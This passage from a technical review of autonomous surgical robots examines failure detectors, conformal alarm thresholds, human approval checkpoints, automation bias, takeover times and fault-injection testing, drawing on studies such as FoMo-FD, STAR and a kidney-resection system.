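The fixed camera raised no false alarms but missed more than half of the failures, including all 20 insecure grasps of the needle, probably because the signs of a bad grasp are small and close to the instrument's tip. These misses are a problem for surgery through small incisions, where the endoscope may give a view closer to the fixed camera's. Adding the detector of unusual observations raised the fixed camera's detection rate to 64.1%, still with no false alarms.

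Even in the wrist view, nine of the 14 missed failures were misalignments, in which the robot aimed the ring or the shunt at slightly the wrong place. The robot's motion looks normal in these failures. FoMo-FD also detected only 87.8% of the policies' own failures, compared with 98.7% of those that researchers caused deliberately by disturbing the scene. The lower figure seems a better guide to performance in practice, where most failures will not be deliberate.

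The headline figures also come from one of four trained versions of the model, which differed only in their random starting values. Across all four, the detection rate averaged 93.4% and the false alarm rate 4.7%. The false alarm rate varied a lot between versions, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. The main version's own false alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only two false alarms in 80 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 8.7%.

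FoMo-FD raised its alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, counting only the failures it detected. At the kidney system's speed limit in tissue, a tool would travel about 2 mm in that time. FoMo-FD took longer to detect frozen cameras, 1.7 seconds on average, but Huang and colleagues accept that dedicated checks may be enough for such faults.

### Calculating a threshold from successful runs

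A failure detector triggers a stop when its score crosses a threshold. FoMo-FD sets this threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses successful runs to limit the false alarm rate. The method doesn't require failed runs or assumptions about the shape of the scores' distribution.

The engineer first chooses a, the highest acceptable false alarm rate. She then records N successful runs of the policy, apart from those she will use to test the detector, and notes the highest score in each. Only the peak matters because one score above the threshold is enough to interrupt the run. She sorts the peaks from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the one ranked

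(N + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up.

With 20 runs and a limit of 10%, the rank is 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19. The threshold is therefore the 19th-lowest peak, which is the second highest of the 20.

The guarantee comes from ranking the peak of a new successful run among the peaks of the 20 existing ones. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the others, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 21 places. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the two highest, which has a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%.

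Rounding up and adding one to N matter with so few runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a detector that represents the scene as a graph of objects, omits this correction and therefore treats its false alarm limit as approximate. In the example, omitting it would set the threshold at the 18th-lowest peak and raise the expected false alarm rate to 3/21, or about 14%.

A stricter limit needs more runs. For a = 0.01, the rank is (N + 1) × 0.99, which must not exceed N because there are only N peaks. That requires at least 99 successful runs. For a = 0.05, the minimum is 19, which is the number Huang and colleagues used for each task. Their threshold for each task was therefore the highest peak in its 19 runs.

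With only 19 runs, a detector's false alarm rate can be well above 5%, because the 5% limit is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that an engineer might have recorded. If all 19 peaks come from the lowest 90% of possible peaks, the threshold will be too low and the true false alarm rate will exceed 10%. The chance of that is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. A hospital has only one calibrated detector, so it should probably ask for more runs than the formula's minimum.

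Engineers can also vary the threshold during a run to follow the usual rise and fall of the scores. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *SAFECAST* (2026) do this for general-purpose robots. For FoMo-FD, a varying threshold removed the two false alarms in the wrist view but reduced the detection rate to 87.5%. This method also assumes that runs proceed at a similar pace. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues for a constant threshold because changed conditions can alter the robot's speed, so that the same moment in two runs no longer matches the same stage of the task. Operations vary in pace from patient to patient, which favours a constant threshold or one tied to the surgical phase instead of elapsed time.

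### What the guarantee leaves out

The conformal limit applies only to false alarms. The calculation uses no failed runs, so it cannot guarantee that a failure will score above the threshold. FoMo-FD's fixed view had the same 5% limit as its wrist view but missed 172 of the 320 failures. A detector that produced random scores would also satisfy the limit, although it would detect very few failures. Engineers can estimate the detection rate only by testing the detector on failures, and the estimate applies only to the kinds of failure tested.

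The limit also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that swapping the new run with any calibration run would not change the statistics. Images within one run depend heavily on each other, but taking a single peak per run avoids that problem. The runs themselves can still differ. Ward and colleagues note that the guarantee may not strictly hold after deployment because the environment or the operator's behaviour can change, hardware can wear and sensors can drift. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) applies the same condition to STAC, a detector that checks whether a policy's actions stay consistent over time.

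In surgery, a single unusual patient may break the assumption. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector on 99 operations on patients with little fat around the organ. A patient with more fat could produce unusual scores throughout an operation that is going well, and the 1% limit would not apply to her. Conversely, if a new camera produces smoother images, all scores may fall, and a failure that used to raise an alarm may stay below the old threshold.

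*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* found that the scores of successful runs stayed similar on tasks absent from its calibration data, which is somewhat reassuring. This result comes from particular robots and tasks, so a surgical team would have to check whether it holds for its own. The team could do this easily by recording the peak score of each successful operation. If much more than 5% of these scores exceed a threshold that only 5% were expected to exceed, the calibration is probably out of date.

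### When most alarms are false

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector's false alarm rate is low. The table applies FoMo-FD's wrist-view rates, 95.6% detection and 2.5% false alarms, to 10,000 runs.

| Share of runs that fail | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2,510 | 184 | 93% |
| 10% | 956 | 225 | 81% |
| 1% | 96 | 248 | 28% |
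| 0.1% | 10 | 250 | 4% |

The policies in Huang and colleagues' study failed in 21 of 80 undisturbed runs, or 26%. At that rate, nearly every alarm would be real and the detector would seem excellent, but no hospital would use a policy that failed so often. If better training reduced the failure rate to 1%, about 28% of alarms would be real with the same detector. Using the average rates across the four trained versions, the share would be only 17%.

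The detector can still be useful when the failure rate is 1%, because an alarm raises the probability of failure to 28%. That may well justify a look at the screen, but it is weaker grounds for abandoning the procedure. A supervisor who has seen several false alarms may also take the next one less seriously.

False alarms are more likely in longer operations. Suppose that a separate detector monitors each of the 17 steps in the gallbladder procedure and that each detector has a 2.5% false alarm rate. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a procedure where nothing goes wrong is 1 − 0.975¹⁷, or about 35%. With a 4.7% rate per step, the chance is about 56%.

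False alarms, like failures, may cluster, for instance in patients with unusual anatomy. They would then interrupt fewer procedures, but the average would still be 0.425 false alarms per procedure.

If the steps are independent, each would need a false alarm rate of about 0.3% to keep the rate for the whole procedure at 5%. The conformal formula would then require at least 331 successful runs of every step. Engineers could instead treat the operation as one long run and record only the highest score from each complete procedure. Nineteen successful procedures would then be enough for a 5% limit, without assuming that the steps are independent. But a single threshold would be too lenient in steps where scores are normally low, so engineers would first have to put the scores for different steps on a common scale.

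### Retracting a guidewire automatically

Calibration matters even more when an alarm triggers a movement. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that steers a guidewire and catheter from the jugular vein in the neck towards a large vein along the top of the brain. Doctors can place electrodes there to record brain signals without opening the skull. The researchers divided the route into two tasks, A and B, and trained the robot in simulation on artificial variations of one patient's anatomy. They kept a second anatomy for testing.

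Unlike FoMo-FD, the guidewire robot's failure predictor was trained on both successful and failed runs, all simulated. It tracks three points near the tip of the guidewire and estimates the probability of failure within the next 20 control steps. A probability of at least 0.50 produces a visual warning. If the probability stays above 0.80 for six steps in a row, the robot pulls the guidewire back for ten steps.

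In simulation, the warning worked almost perfectly.

| Anatomy and task | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Training anatomy, A | 36 of 36 | 5 of 214 (2.3%) |
| Training anatomy, B | 4 of 4 | 2 of 246 (0.8%) |
| New anatomy, A | 144 of 145 (99.3%) | 7 of 105 (6.7%) |
| New anatomy, B | 21 of 21 | 2 of 229 (0.9%) |

The typical warning came about three seconds before the failure. The researchers then tested the system on rigid 3-D-printed models of the same veins, where the robot succeeded in 14 of 20 runs. The estimated risk rose before the failures, but it also rose in successful runs. In those runs, it averaged more than 50% for much of the later part of task A and climbed to between 40% and 60% in task B, so a large share of the successful runs probably triggered a warning.

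Robertshaw and colleagues suggest that the guidewire's motion, its timing or its coordinates in the X-ray images differed from those in the simulation. Timing seems a particularly good candidate because one of the predictor's inputs measures how far the run has progressed. If this input reflects elapsed time, and if many simulated failures were runs that hit the time limit, the predictor may partly have learned to associate long runs with failure. Successful runs took 10 to 13 seconds on average in simulation, but between about 85 and 190 seconds on the slower physical robot, so a slow success could resemble an approaching failure. The researchers could test this by retraining the predictor without the progress input.

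A needless warning takes up some attention, but a needless retraction is riskier because it moves a wire inside a vein. Ten steps at the simulation's control rate and the full speed of 40 mm per second would withdraw the guidewire by about 53 mm, a quarter of the route for task A in the new anatomy. The physical robot was slower and probably moved the wire less. Still, as Robertshaw and colleagues point out, retraction could prolong the procedure, rub the wire repeatedly against the vessel wall or interrupt a run that would have recovered by itself.

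They ran no matching trials without retraction, so nobody can tell whether retraction prevented any failures. They don't claim it is safe or beneficial, and they recommend that an operator arm and supervise the response for now. Until a trial compares the responses, the predictor seems better suited to warning the operator, or at most to holding the wire still briefly.

Recalibrating on physical runs might help, but few are available. With 14 successful runs, the lowest false alarm limit the conformal formula allows is 1/15, or about 7%, and that assumes one threshold suits both tasks and both anatomies. Where the scores of successful and failed runs overlap, a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms on the successful runs will also miss some of the failures.

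### Handing over when confidence is low

Thompson and colleagues tested a gentler response, in which the robot stops and a person takes over. Their robot, also a da Vinci Research Kit, grips a piece of tissue and moves it until the tissue reaches a target shape. An ensemble of five networks proposes each movement. The team trained all five in simulation on a soft box, then tested them on excised chicken and beef without further training.

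In 30 trials, successes and failures differed in how much the disagreement between the five networks changed after the robot's first movement. Disagreement usually fell sharply in successful trials and fell less in failed ones. The amount of disagreement itself hardly separated the two, possibly because some starting shapes are harder than others, which affects disagreement whether or not the robot is making progress.

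The researchers used those 30 trials to set thresholds for the change in disagreement, one for the gripper's position and one for its rotation. They then ran 20 new trials on chicken and 20 on beef, without adjusting the thresholds for beef. If the change after the first movement crossed the threshold, a person finished the task by teleoperation.

| Threshold | Needed handovers that the robot requested | Unneeded handovers that it requested |
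|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 of 21 | 4 of 19 |
| Rotation | 19 of 21 | 8 of 19 |
| Either of the two | 20 of 21 | 9 of 19 |

Working alone, the robot would have failed in 21 of the 40 trials, or 52.5%. The position threshold reduced this to the two undetected failures, or 5%. The improvement is large partly because the robot was so unreliable. In an earlier set of 15 deliberately difficult trials, with poor grips, unusual shapes or targets that needed several kinds of movement, it had succeeded only once. The robot also handed over after a single movement that had cut nothing, so the person could still complete the task easily. A surgeon who takes over halfway through a cut may be able to salvage much less.

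The position threshold did not transfer well to a two-arm task in which a person controlled one arm and the robot the other. In ten trials, the robot asked for help seven times and needed it once. The rotation threshold, which had caused more unneeded requests in the first experiment, triggered one request, in the trial where the robot needed help. One failure is too few to show that rotation is the better signal for that task, but the six unneeded requests show that a threshold can become far too cautious when the task changes.

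STAR's developers have tried a similar approach when suturing synthetic tissue. The robot placed stitches on its own when its confidence was high and otherwise prompted an operator to adjust the position. Its placement accuracy was 85.4% when it worked alone and 98.1% with 25% human intervention. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) proposes handing control to the surgeon whenever an ensemble's uncertainty indicates an unfamiliar situation, and possibly training the system further on the surgeon's corrections. Most earlier designs switch control at fixed points in the task, regardless of the robot's uncertainty.

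Thompson and colleagues also give a way to choose between thresholds. If every failure is equally costly, the best threshold minimises

missed failures + q × needless requests,

where q is the probability that a needless request causes a failure elsewhere, for instance by distracting a surgeon from another patient. In their 40 trials, the position threshold gave 2 + 4q, and the combination of both thresholds gave 1 + 9q. The two are equal at q = 0.2. The more sensitive combination is therefore better only if fewer than one in five needless requests leads to a failure.

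Treating all errors as equally harmful is hard to defend in an operation, where some require only another attempt and others are permanent. The same formula can account for this if it weights each missed failure by its harm. A detector should then be more sensitive just before a clip closes or a blade enters tissue, even if that causes more false alarms. It can be less sensitive while the instrument is still approaching, because the system has time to wait for a second sign of trouble before calling the surgeon.

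## Placing human checkpoints and handing over control

A failure detector requests help only when its score is high enough, so it can miss a failure in which the robot's movements look normal. At a human checkpoint, the system stops every time and waits for a person, whatever the score. How well this protects the patient depends on that person's judgement, and the evidence on how well people check machines is mixed.

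### Where to put a checkpoint

A checkpoint is most useful just before an irreversible action, which in most operations means closing a clip, cutting, firing a stapler or applying energy. *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* (İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay, 2026) applies this rule to a design for a tiny robot that would work inside the womb. The robot would find its own way to a polyp, but a doctor would have to approve cutting the polyp out. The robot is still only a concept that was discussed with ten experts, so nobody knows how well the rule would work in practice.

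Actions that the robot can safely repeat, such as moving the camera, don't need approval. Whether gripping needs a checkpoint depends on the tissue. If the robot misses its grasp on a gallbladder, it can usually just try again, but surgeons avoid gripping a tumour directly because it could rupture and spread cancer cells.

Within a step, the checkpoint should come as late as possible. In one recovery recorded in *SRT-H*, the clip applier reached for both of the gallbladder's tubes instead of one. A surgeon who approved the clip before the arm moved would have approved a correct instruction, because the error had not yet happened. If the checkpoint comes with the jaws open around the tissue, she can see what they are about to close on.

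In the kidney system, approval comes somewhat earlier. The system takes an image and plans a cut, and the supervisor approves the plan. After that, the gripper pulls the tumour up to 3 mm further to the side while the other arm cuts, so the supervisor has approved a cut through tissue that is about to move. A second checkpoint after the pull would catch more errors, but the camera would first have to move back into position.

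### What the supervisor needs to see

The display should show the proposed action on a current image, with the unprocessed camera picture beside it. In the kidney experiment, the supervisor rejected plans when the software's 3-D anatomy differed substantially from the visible parts of the phantom. A supervisor who saw only the software's version could not have made that comparison.

It also helps to show the supervisor where the software's estimate is uncertain. The network in the kidney system can produce uncertainty values for its estimate, and Kilmer and colleagues suggest using them to trigger re-planning automatically. The supervisor's screen could also use these values to shade the uncertain parts of the tumour's outline. The values would not reveal an error to which the network assigns low uncertainty.

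In surgery through small incisions, the supervisor also needs to see the robot from outside, because a plan can look perfect through the endoscope while an arm outside the body is about to hit the assistant. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* (Kuzmych, Lococo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the surgeon at a console cannot see the bedside. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* describes clashes between robotic arms as a common result of surgeons losing awareness of what is happening around the table.

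### Why silence must count as refusal

The robot has to wait for the supervisor's explicit approval before it goes ahead. Letting it proceed unless she objects within, say, five seconds could save time, but she may be silent because she is talking to the anaesthetist or because her display has frozen. The software receives no input in either case, just as it would if she had studied the plan and agreed with it, so only an explicit approval can distinguish agreement from the other two.

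A checkpoint needs a time limit like any other pause, but reaching the limit should alert a second person and never start the cut.

An approval should also expire if the tissue moves too far before the robot acts. STAR, a robot that has sutured the bowels of live pigs, inserts its needle during the pause at the end of each breath. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) reports that the tissue stays still for about 1.1 seconds and the needle takes 0.5 seconds. Hardly anyone could study the view and approve it in the remaining 0.6 seconds, so the needle has to wait for a later breath, when the tissue may have shifted. A safe design would compare the tissue's position at that moment with its position at approval, and ask for approval again if the two differ by more than a set distance.

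### Approving actions, approving plans, or watching

Designers can let the supervisor approve each action, approve a plan that covers one or more actions, or watch continuously with the power to veto.

| | Approving each action | Approving each plan | Watching with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Firing the needle in STAR's pig operations | STAR's plan for a row of stitches | The emergency halt in the kidney system |
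| If the supervisor does nothing | The robot waits | The robot waits, but only before the plan starts | The robot continues |
| Main weakness | So many requests that approval may become a habit | Tissue can move after the approval | She has to notice the problem and react in time |

Watching is probably the weakest of these protections on its own. Thompson and colleagues note that it places a large burden on the supervisor, who has to monitor the robot constantly and correctly predict what it will do next. A veto is still worth having because the supervisor can use it between approvals, when a checkpoint can't help.

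The difference between approving actions and approving plans depends on how much each plan contains. One STAR plan can cover a whole row of stitches. Each of the kidney system's plans covers a single cut, so its supervisor comes close to approving every action.

### Twenty rejected plans

Kilmer and colleagues logged each time the supervisor sent the kidney system back to take a new image and plan again. This happened 20 times in the eight re-imaging resections, which involved 77 cuts. If each of these counts as one rejected plan, the supervisor saw 97 plans and rejected about one in five. Only one rejection was for the first ring-shaped cut. The other 19 were for the deeper cuts, where the margin tissue increasingly hides the tumour.

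The table lists the eight resections, two for each patient, all done on copies of the patients' kidneys. The last column gives the duration of each resection divided by the number of plans the supervisor saw.

| Patient's kidney | Cuts | Rejected plans | Duration | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 min 55 s | 60 s |
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 9 min 56 s | 54 s |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 min 53 s | 59 s |
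| 2 | 9 | 8 | 17 min 37 s | 62 s |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 11 min 59 s | 60 s |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 15 min 17 s | 65 s |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 min 17 s | 62 s |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 9 min 24 s | 51 s |

Kilmer and colleagues trace the rejections to image segmentation, the step in which software picks out the pixels that belong to the kidney. The supervisor clicks on the kidney once in the first image, and the software reuses that point for every later image. When the software labeled some of the background as kidney, the network received a distorted surface and estimated the anatomy incorrectly.

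Nobody knows how many of the 20 rejected plans would have caused harm, because the robot never carried them out. Researchers could find out on phantoms by taking a CT scan after each rejection and measuring how close the rejected cut would have come to the tumour. Without that measurement, they can tell from the log that the supervisor used the checkpoint, but not how much damage it prevented.

The log also contains little information about errors the supervisor missed. None of the 77 approved cuts entered the tumour, but the closest cuts came several millimetres nearer to it than planned. Either the supervisor approved some plans that were moderately wrong, or the tissue moved after approval. The segmentation errors were probably easier to spot, because they could distort the whole picture.

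It is also unknown how long the approvals took, because Kilmer and colleagues don't report that time separately. The time per plan is similar in all eight resections, so a rejected plan seems to have taken about as long as an approved plan and its cut together. That is surprising, because a rejected plan involves no cutting and the software needs only about a third of a second to process a new image. Much of the extra minute may have been spent on the supervisor's thinking or on attempts to get a better image. But the suction failures on the second patient's kidney also took time, so eight resections aren't enough to settle the question.

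### Suturing the bowels of live pigs

STAR offers stronger evidence in one respect, because it operated on living animals. Saeidi and colleagues used it to rejoin the cut ends of the small bowel in four pigs through small openings in the abdomen. A surgeon did the same operation by hand on a fifth pig for comparison.

The robot proposed where to put the stitches, and the operator approved the plan. After each stitch, the system took a new image and compared the positions of fluorescent markers on the bowel. If any marker had moved more than 3 mm, the system advised the operator to start a new plan, because a shift of that size exceeds half of the suturing tool's jaw. This is close to a system pausing itself during surgery on a living animal.

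In the pig operations, the team added human approvals that it had not used on artificial bowel. The operator adjusted the robot's position before the first stitch and approved each firing of the needle. The software that recognised pauses in breathing was right in only 90% of 60 cases sampled from these operations, so having a person check before the needle fired seems a sensible precaution.

A person had to correct the robot on 29 of the 86 stitches in the four pigs, about one in three, compared with 20 of 118 on artificial bowel. Nearly half of the 29 were at the corners of the bowel, which are hard to reach. The corrections averaged 3.9 mm, and the largest was 8.2 mm. The surgeon did no better, repositioning the needle nine times in 21 stitches, but with only one surgeon and one pig, the comparison means little.

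All four pigs survived the week of follow-up, and their tissue healed about as well as the comparison animal's. Two of the robot's joins and the surgeon's join held 1.2 psi, the highest pressure in the test. The robot's other two joins failed at 0.12 and 0.23 psi. Saeidi and colleagues describe the average as consistent with the results of their earlier open operations, but the two low values are a reason not to treat the approvals and corrections as proof of a sound join.

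Supervision also took time. The robot needed 62 minutes on average and the surgeon about 26. The robot's time included 8.5 minutes of planning and 10.2 minutes of supervision, which together make up about half of the difference.

The corrections worked because a misplaced stitch is immediately visible and the robot can place another one. Saeidi and colleagues want to add a sensor that checks whether both layers of bowel are inside the jaw before the needle fires. The check would then come before a mistake instead of after it, and the operator would have one less task.

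### Approving by habit

Critics of human checkpoints argue that supervisors start to approve by habit, lose track of the operation while the machine works, and take over too late when it fails. Most of the relevant measurements come from outside surgery.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated only 19.8% of cases correctly, down from 79.7%. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

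Other experiments found a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Correct advice fixed a wrong judgement in only 29, so changes of mind introduced errors more often than they removed them. Time pressure did not make wrong advice overturn correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors worse. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the radiology figures, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right.

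People can also distrust a machine too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets followed wrong advice at a rate of 3.9%, and the public at 9.0%. Rejecting a good surgical plan is safer than approving a bad one, but each needless rejection can prolong the time a kidney goes without blood.

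A biased supervisor can still be worth having. Suppose that one plan in a hundred is dangerous and that an operation needs 12 plans, roughly the average in the kidney experiment. Without a checkpoint, about 11% of operations would include a dangerous cut. If the supervisor caught 45.5% of the dangerous plans, the experienced radiologists' accuracy when given wrong advice, that would fall to about 6%. At the inexperienced readers' 19.8%, it would be about 9%. The checkpoint helps in both cases, but much less than its designers might assume. These rates may not carry over to surgery, because approving a plan isn't the same task as reading a mammogram.

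Better software may make the problem worse. The supervisor of the kidney system had good reason to stay alert, because one plan in five was bad enough to reject. If improved segmentation reduced that to one in 500, she could go 40 operations without seeing a bad plan, then have to recognise one after approving hundreds in a row.

Frequent false alarms can also cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond less to later alarms. At realistic failure rates, most of a detector's alarms could be false. But none of the experimental systems discussed so far has operated on patients for long enough to measure alarm fatigue in automated surgery. The closest evidence is about trust. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), people supervised a robot while doing a second task. Their average trust rating was 7.4 after the robot succeeded, 7.0 after it asked for help and 6.6 after it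 failed. Asking for help therefore reduced trust less than failing did, but the ratings don't show what would happen after dozens of needless requests.

### Taking over too late

A supervisor who has lost track of the operation needs time to understand it before she can act. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports that the team at the bedside can disengage when the robot reduces their workload. That finding comes from teleoperated surgery, where the surgeon remains busy, but in automated surgery she could disengage too. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all the patients interviewed expected the surgeon to be physically present throughout, but being in the room does not guarantee that she is following the operation.

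Takeover times are easier to find for cars and industrial robots than for surgery. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) measured an average takeover time of about 8 seconds in a driving simulator, which fell to 4.4 seconds with a two-phase handover that used force feedback. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2025) cites a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers under no time pressure. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes an industrial robot that an operator took over within 3 to 10 seconds of stopping it.

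The table converts these times into the distance a surgical tool would travel at the kidney system's cutting speed of 2 mm per second if it kept moving until the person had control.

| Setting | Takeover time | Distance at 2 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator, ordinary handover | 8.0 s | 16 mm |
| Driving simulator, two-phase handover | 4.4 s | 9 mm |
| Driving without time pressure | 1.9 to 25.7 s | 4 to 51 mm |
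| Industrial bolting robot | 3 to 10 s | 6 to 20 mm |

Nearly all of these distances exceed the 6 mm margin around the tumour, so a surgeon can't be expected to correct a cut in time by taking over while the tool is moving. The robot has to stop, which it can do within milliseconds, before it transfers control. A car on a motorway can't do this, so driving studies probably overstate the danger of a slow takeover for operations in which the robot can safely wait. The studies are more relevant to sudden bleeding, which continues after the robot stops.

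STAR provides a rough estimate of how long corrections take in surgery. Supervision took about 41 minutes across the four pigs and included 29 corrections, so each correction took at most 84 seconds on average. The true average is probably lower, because supervision seems to have included approvals too. This estimate also covers the whole correction, not just the time to gain control.

An operator can also take over quickly but do it badly. The operator of the bolting robot failed in one of 20 trials because the robot collided with itself and the operator did not notice, even though the screen showed the robot's full posture. In a driving study, *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, a few participants never responded to some of the requests to take over. The automation had to intervene in most of the takeovers, yet most participants thought they had handled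 the situation themselves. A surgeon might similarly believe that she is holding a vessel closed when the robot is doing it.

### Making checkpoints harder to approve without thinking

One answer to these objections is to use fewer checkpoints and place them better. If the gallbladder robot needed approval only before it closed a clip or made a cut, the surgeon could give each request more attention than if she had to approve all 17 steps. This argument is plausible, but confirming it would require a trial that compares different numbers of checkpoints in surgery. Removing prompts can also do harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that when an AI withheld its uncertain predictions, clinicians suffered less from automation bias overall but missed more positive cases. Perhaps some took the absence of a warning as reassurance.

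Rejecting a plan should be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. In the kidney system, a rejection seems to delay the operation by about a minute, while an approval lets it continue immediately, so the design may unintentionally encourage approval. Faster re-imaging would reduce that pressure.

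The surgeon could also commit to her own judgement first, for example by marking where she thinks the tumour ends before she sees the robot's plan. The pathologists made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, and reversed them to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments. Estimating first may have protected them, but the experiment had no group that saw the AI's advice first.

A surgeon can't catch the error by attention alone when a plan agrees with a wrong estimate of the anatomy, so they also need an independent view. Kilmer and colleagues propose adding ultrasound and near-infrared fluorescence imaging and alerting the surgeon when these disagree with the network. But fluorescence shows only the first few millimetres of tissue, and ultrasound can't image across the cuts. Changing instruments for a scan also takes time while the kidney has no blood supply. An independent check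 before the first deep cut may therefore be more practical than one before every cut.

Teams can rehearse checkpoints as they rehearse emergency undocking. A useful drill would include some deliberately wrong plans, because a supervisor who sees only correct ones learns to approve every plan. It could borrow from a study by Levendovics and colleagues, who used a da Vinci console as a driving simulator. Their 15 drivers typed text messages while the car drove itself, until an alarm gave them three seconds to respond to a pedestrian. Some alarms were false, and the researchers penalised needless braking. After each drive, they asked the drivers what had been happening around them. In a surgical version, the team could pause a simulated operation without warning and ask the surgeon which vessel is clamped and what the robot is about to cut. Wrong answers would show that she had lost track of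 the operation, without putting a patient at risk.

### A handover step by step

Suppose the kidney system detects, between two cuts, that the tumour's estimated position has jumped by 5 mm although the gripper moved only 2 mm. The following sequence is a proposal based on the evidence above, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

1. Hold. Both arms stop and the cutting tool loses its power, while the gripper keeps its suction so that the partly detached tumour stays in place. An alarm during a cut would need the same response. Neither arm moves again until a person decides what to do.

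2. Say why. A spoken message and the screen give the measured reason, such as "tumour estimate moved 5 mm, gripper moved 2 mm". A general warning about low confidence would leave the surgeon to work out what to check. Everyone at the table should hear the message, because the assistant may already have seen the cause.

3. Show the state of the instruments and the tissue. Levendovics and colleagues describe three levels of awareness: perceiving what is there, understanding it and predicting what comes next. For the first, the surgeon needs a live image with the position of each instrument. For the second, she needs to know what the gripper is holding, which cuts are complete and how long the artery has been clamped. For the third, the screen should warn her that the tumour may drop if the suction fails.

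4. Transfer control. With a teleoperated robot, the surgeon's hand controls should line up with the instruments before they take effect, or her first movement could jerk the tissue. The da Vinci console has a sensor that detects whether the surgeon's head is in position, and the transfer could require it. In open surgery, as in the kidney experiment, the cutting arm has to withdraw so that she can reach the tumour by hand. The gripper should change hands last, once someone else is supporting the tissue.

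5. Confirm. The surgeon says that she has control and makes a small movement away from anything delicate to check that the instrument responds. The screen shows which arms she controls and which the robot is still holding. If she doesn't confirm, the robot keeps holding and alerts a second person.

6. Decide whether automation may resume. The surgeon makes this decision, and the robot should never restart just because she has let go of the controls. Her work will have changed the tissue, so the old plan and its approval no longer apply. The system needs a new image, a new plan and a new approval.

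Resuming is reasonable when the team has found and removed the cause of the stop. After each of the three suction failures in the kidney experiment, a person restored the gripper's hold and the robot went on to complete the resection. STAR's operator likewise corrected the tool's position and restarted the automated mode. If the tumour's position jumps and nobody can explain it, the surgeon should finish by hand even if a new image looks normal, because the same fault could return during the next cut. The surgeon should also finish by hand if the robot stops twice for the same reason, since the first repair evidently did not fix the cause.

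## Testing a stop mechanism and meeting the regulators' requirements

A successful operation tests a stop mechanism only for false alarms. Engineers need failures to test whether the mechanism catches them, and a system fit for patients should produce very few. If 1% of operations failed, a hospital would have to perform about 5,900 to see 59 failures, the smallest number that can show a detection rate of at least 95% at the usual 95% confidence. Engineers therefore have to cause failures on purpose, a method called fault injection.

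### Injecting faults at each step

Researchers tested RAVEN II by injecting faults into its software, and FoMo-FD mostly by disturbing the scene in front of the robot. An automated system needs both kinds of test, as well as tests that introduce errors into its estimate of the anatomy. The table gives a suggested plan for testing the kidney system.

| Step | Fault to inject | What counts as a pass |
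|---|---|---|
| Taking an image | Send the previous image again | No cut until a new image arrives |
| Finding the kidney in the image | Label some background as kidney | The system pauses, or the supervisor rejects the plan |
| Estimating the tumour's position | Shift the estimate by 1, 2, 4 and 6 mm | A pause at any shift large enough to cause harm |
| Pulling the tissue | Let air into the suction gripper | Both arms stop and the current goes off |
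| Cutting | Move the phantom during the cut | The tool stops before it reaches the tumour |
| Stopping | Block the first stop command | A separate mechanism stops the arms |
| Handing over | Freeze the supervisor's screen | The robot keeps holding and alerts a second person |

Testing several sizes of error is important because even a poor detector might catch a 6 mm jump. Engineers can increase the error in small steps to find the smallest one that triggers a pause, then compare it with the smallest one that causes harm. If the system pauses at 4 mm but a 3 mm error leaves cancer behind, the pause doesn't protect the patient from errors between 3 and 4 mm.

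Engineers should also inject faults before and after each check. The researchers probably corrupted RAVEN II's motor commands after its software had approved them, so a test that corrupted commands only before approval would have missed the weakness. People outside the design team should choose some of the faults and keep them secret from the designers, who tend to test for problems they already had in mind.

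Testing ten faults in each of the kidney system's 15 program states gives 150 combinations. Running each combination 59 times would take 8,850 resections, or about 1,770 hours at 12 minutes each. Simulation can handle that many. The team could then use phantoms to repeat the combinations with the worst simulated results, plus a random sample of the others in case the simulation was wrong about them.

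### Measuring what happens after the stop

For each run, the team should record whether the system missed a failure or raised a false alarm, how long it took to stop, and what harm followed. They should measure the stopping time from the start of the fault until the tool is still and has no power, because a detector's alarm time covers only part of that delay.

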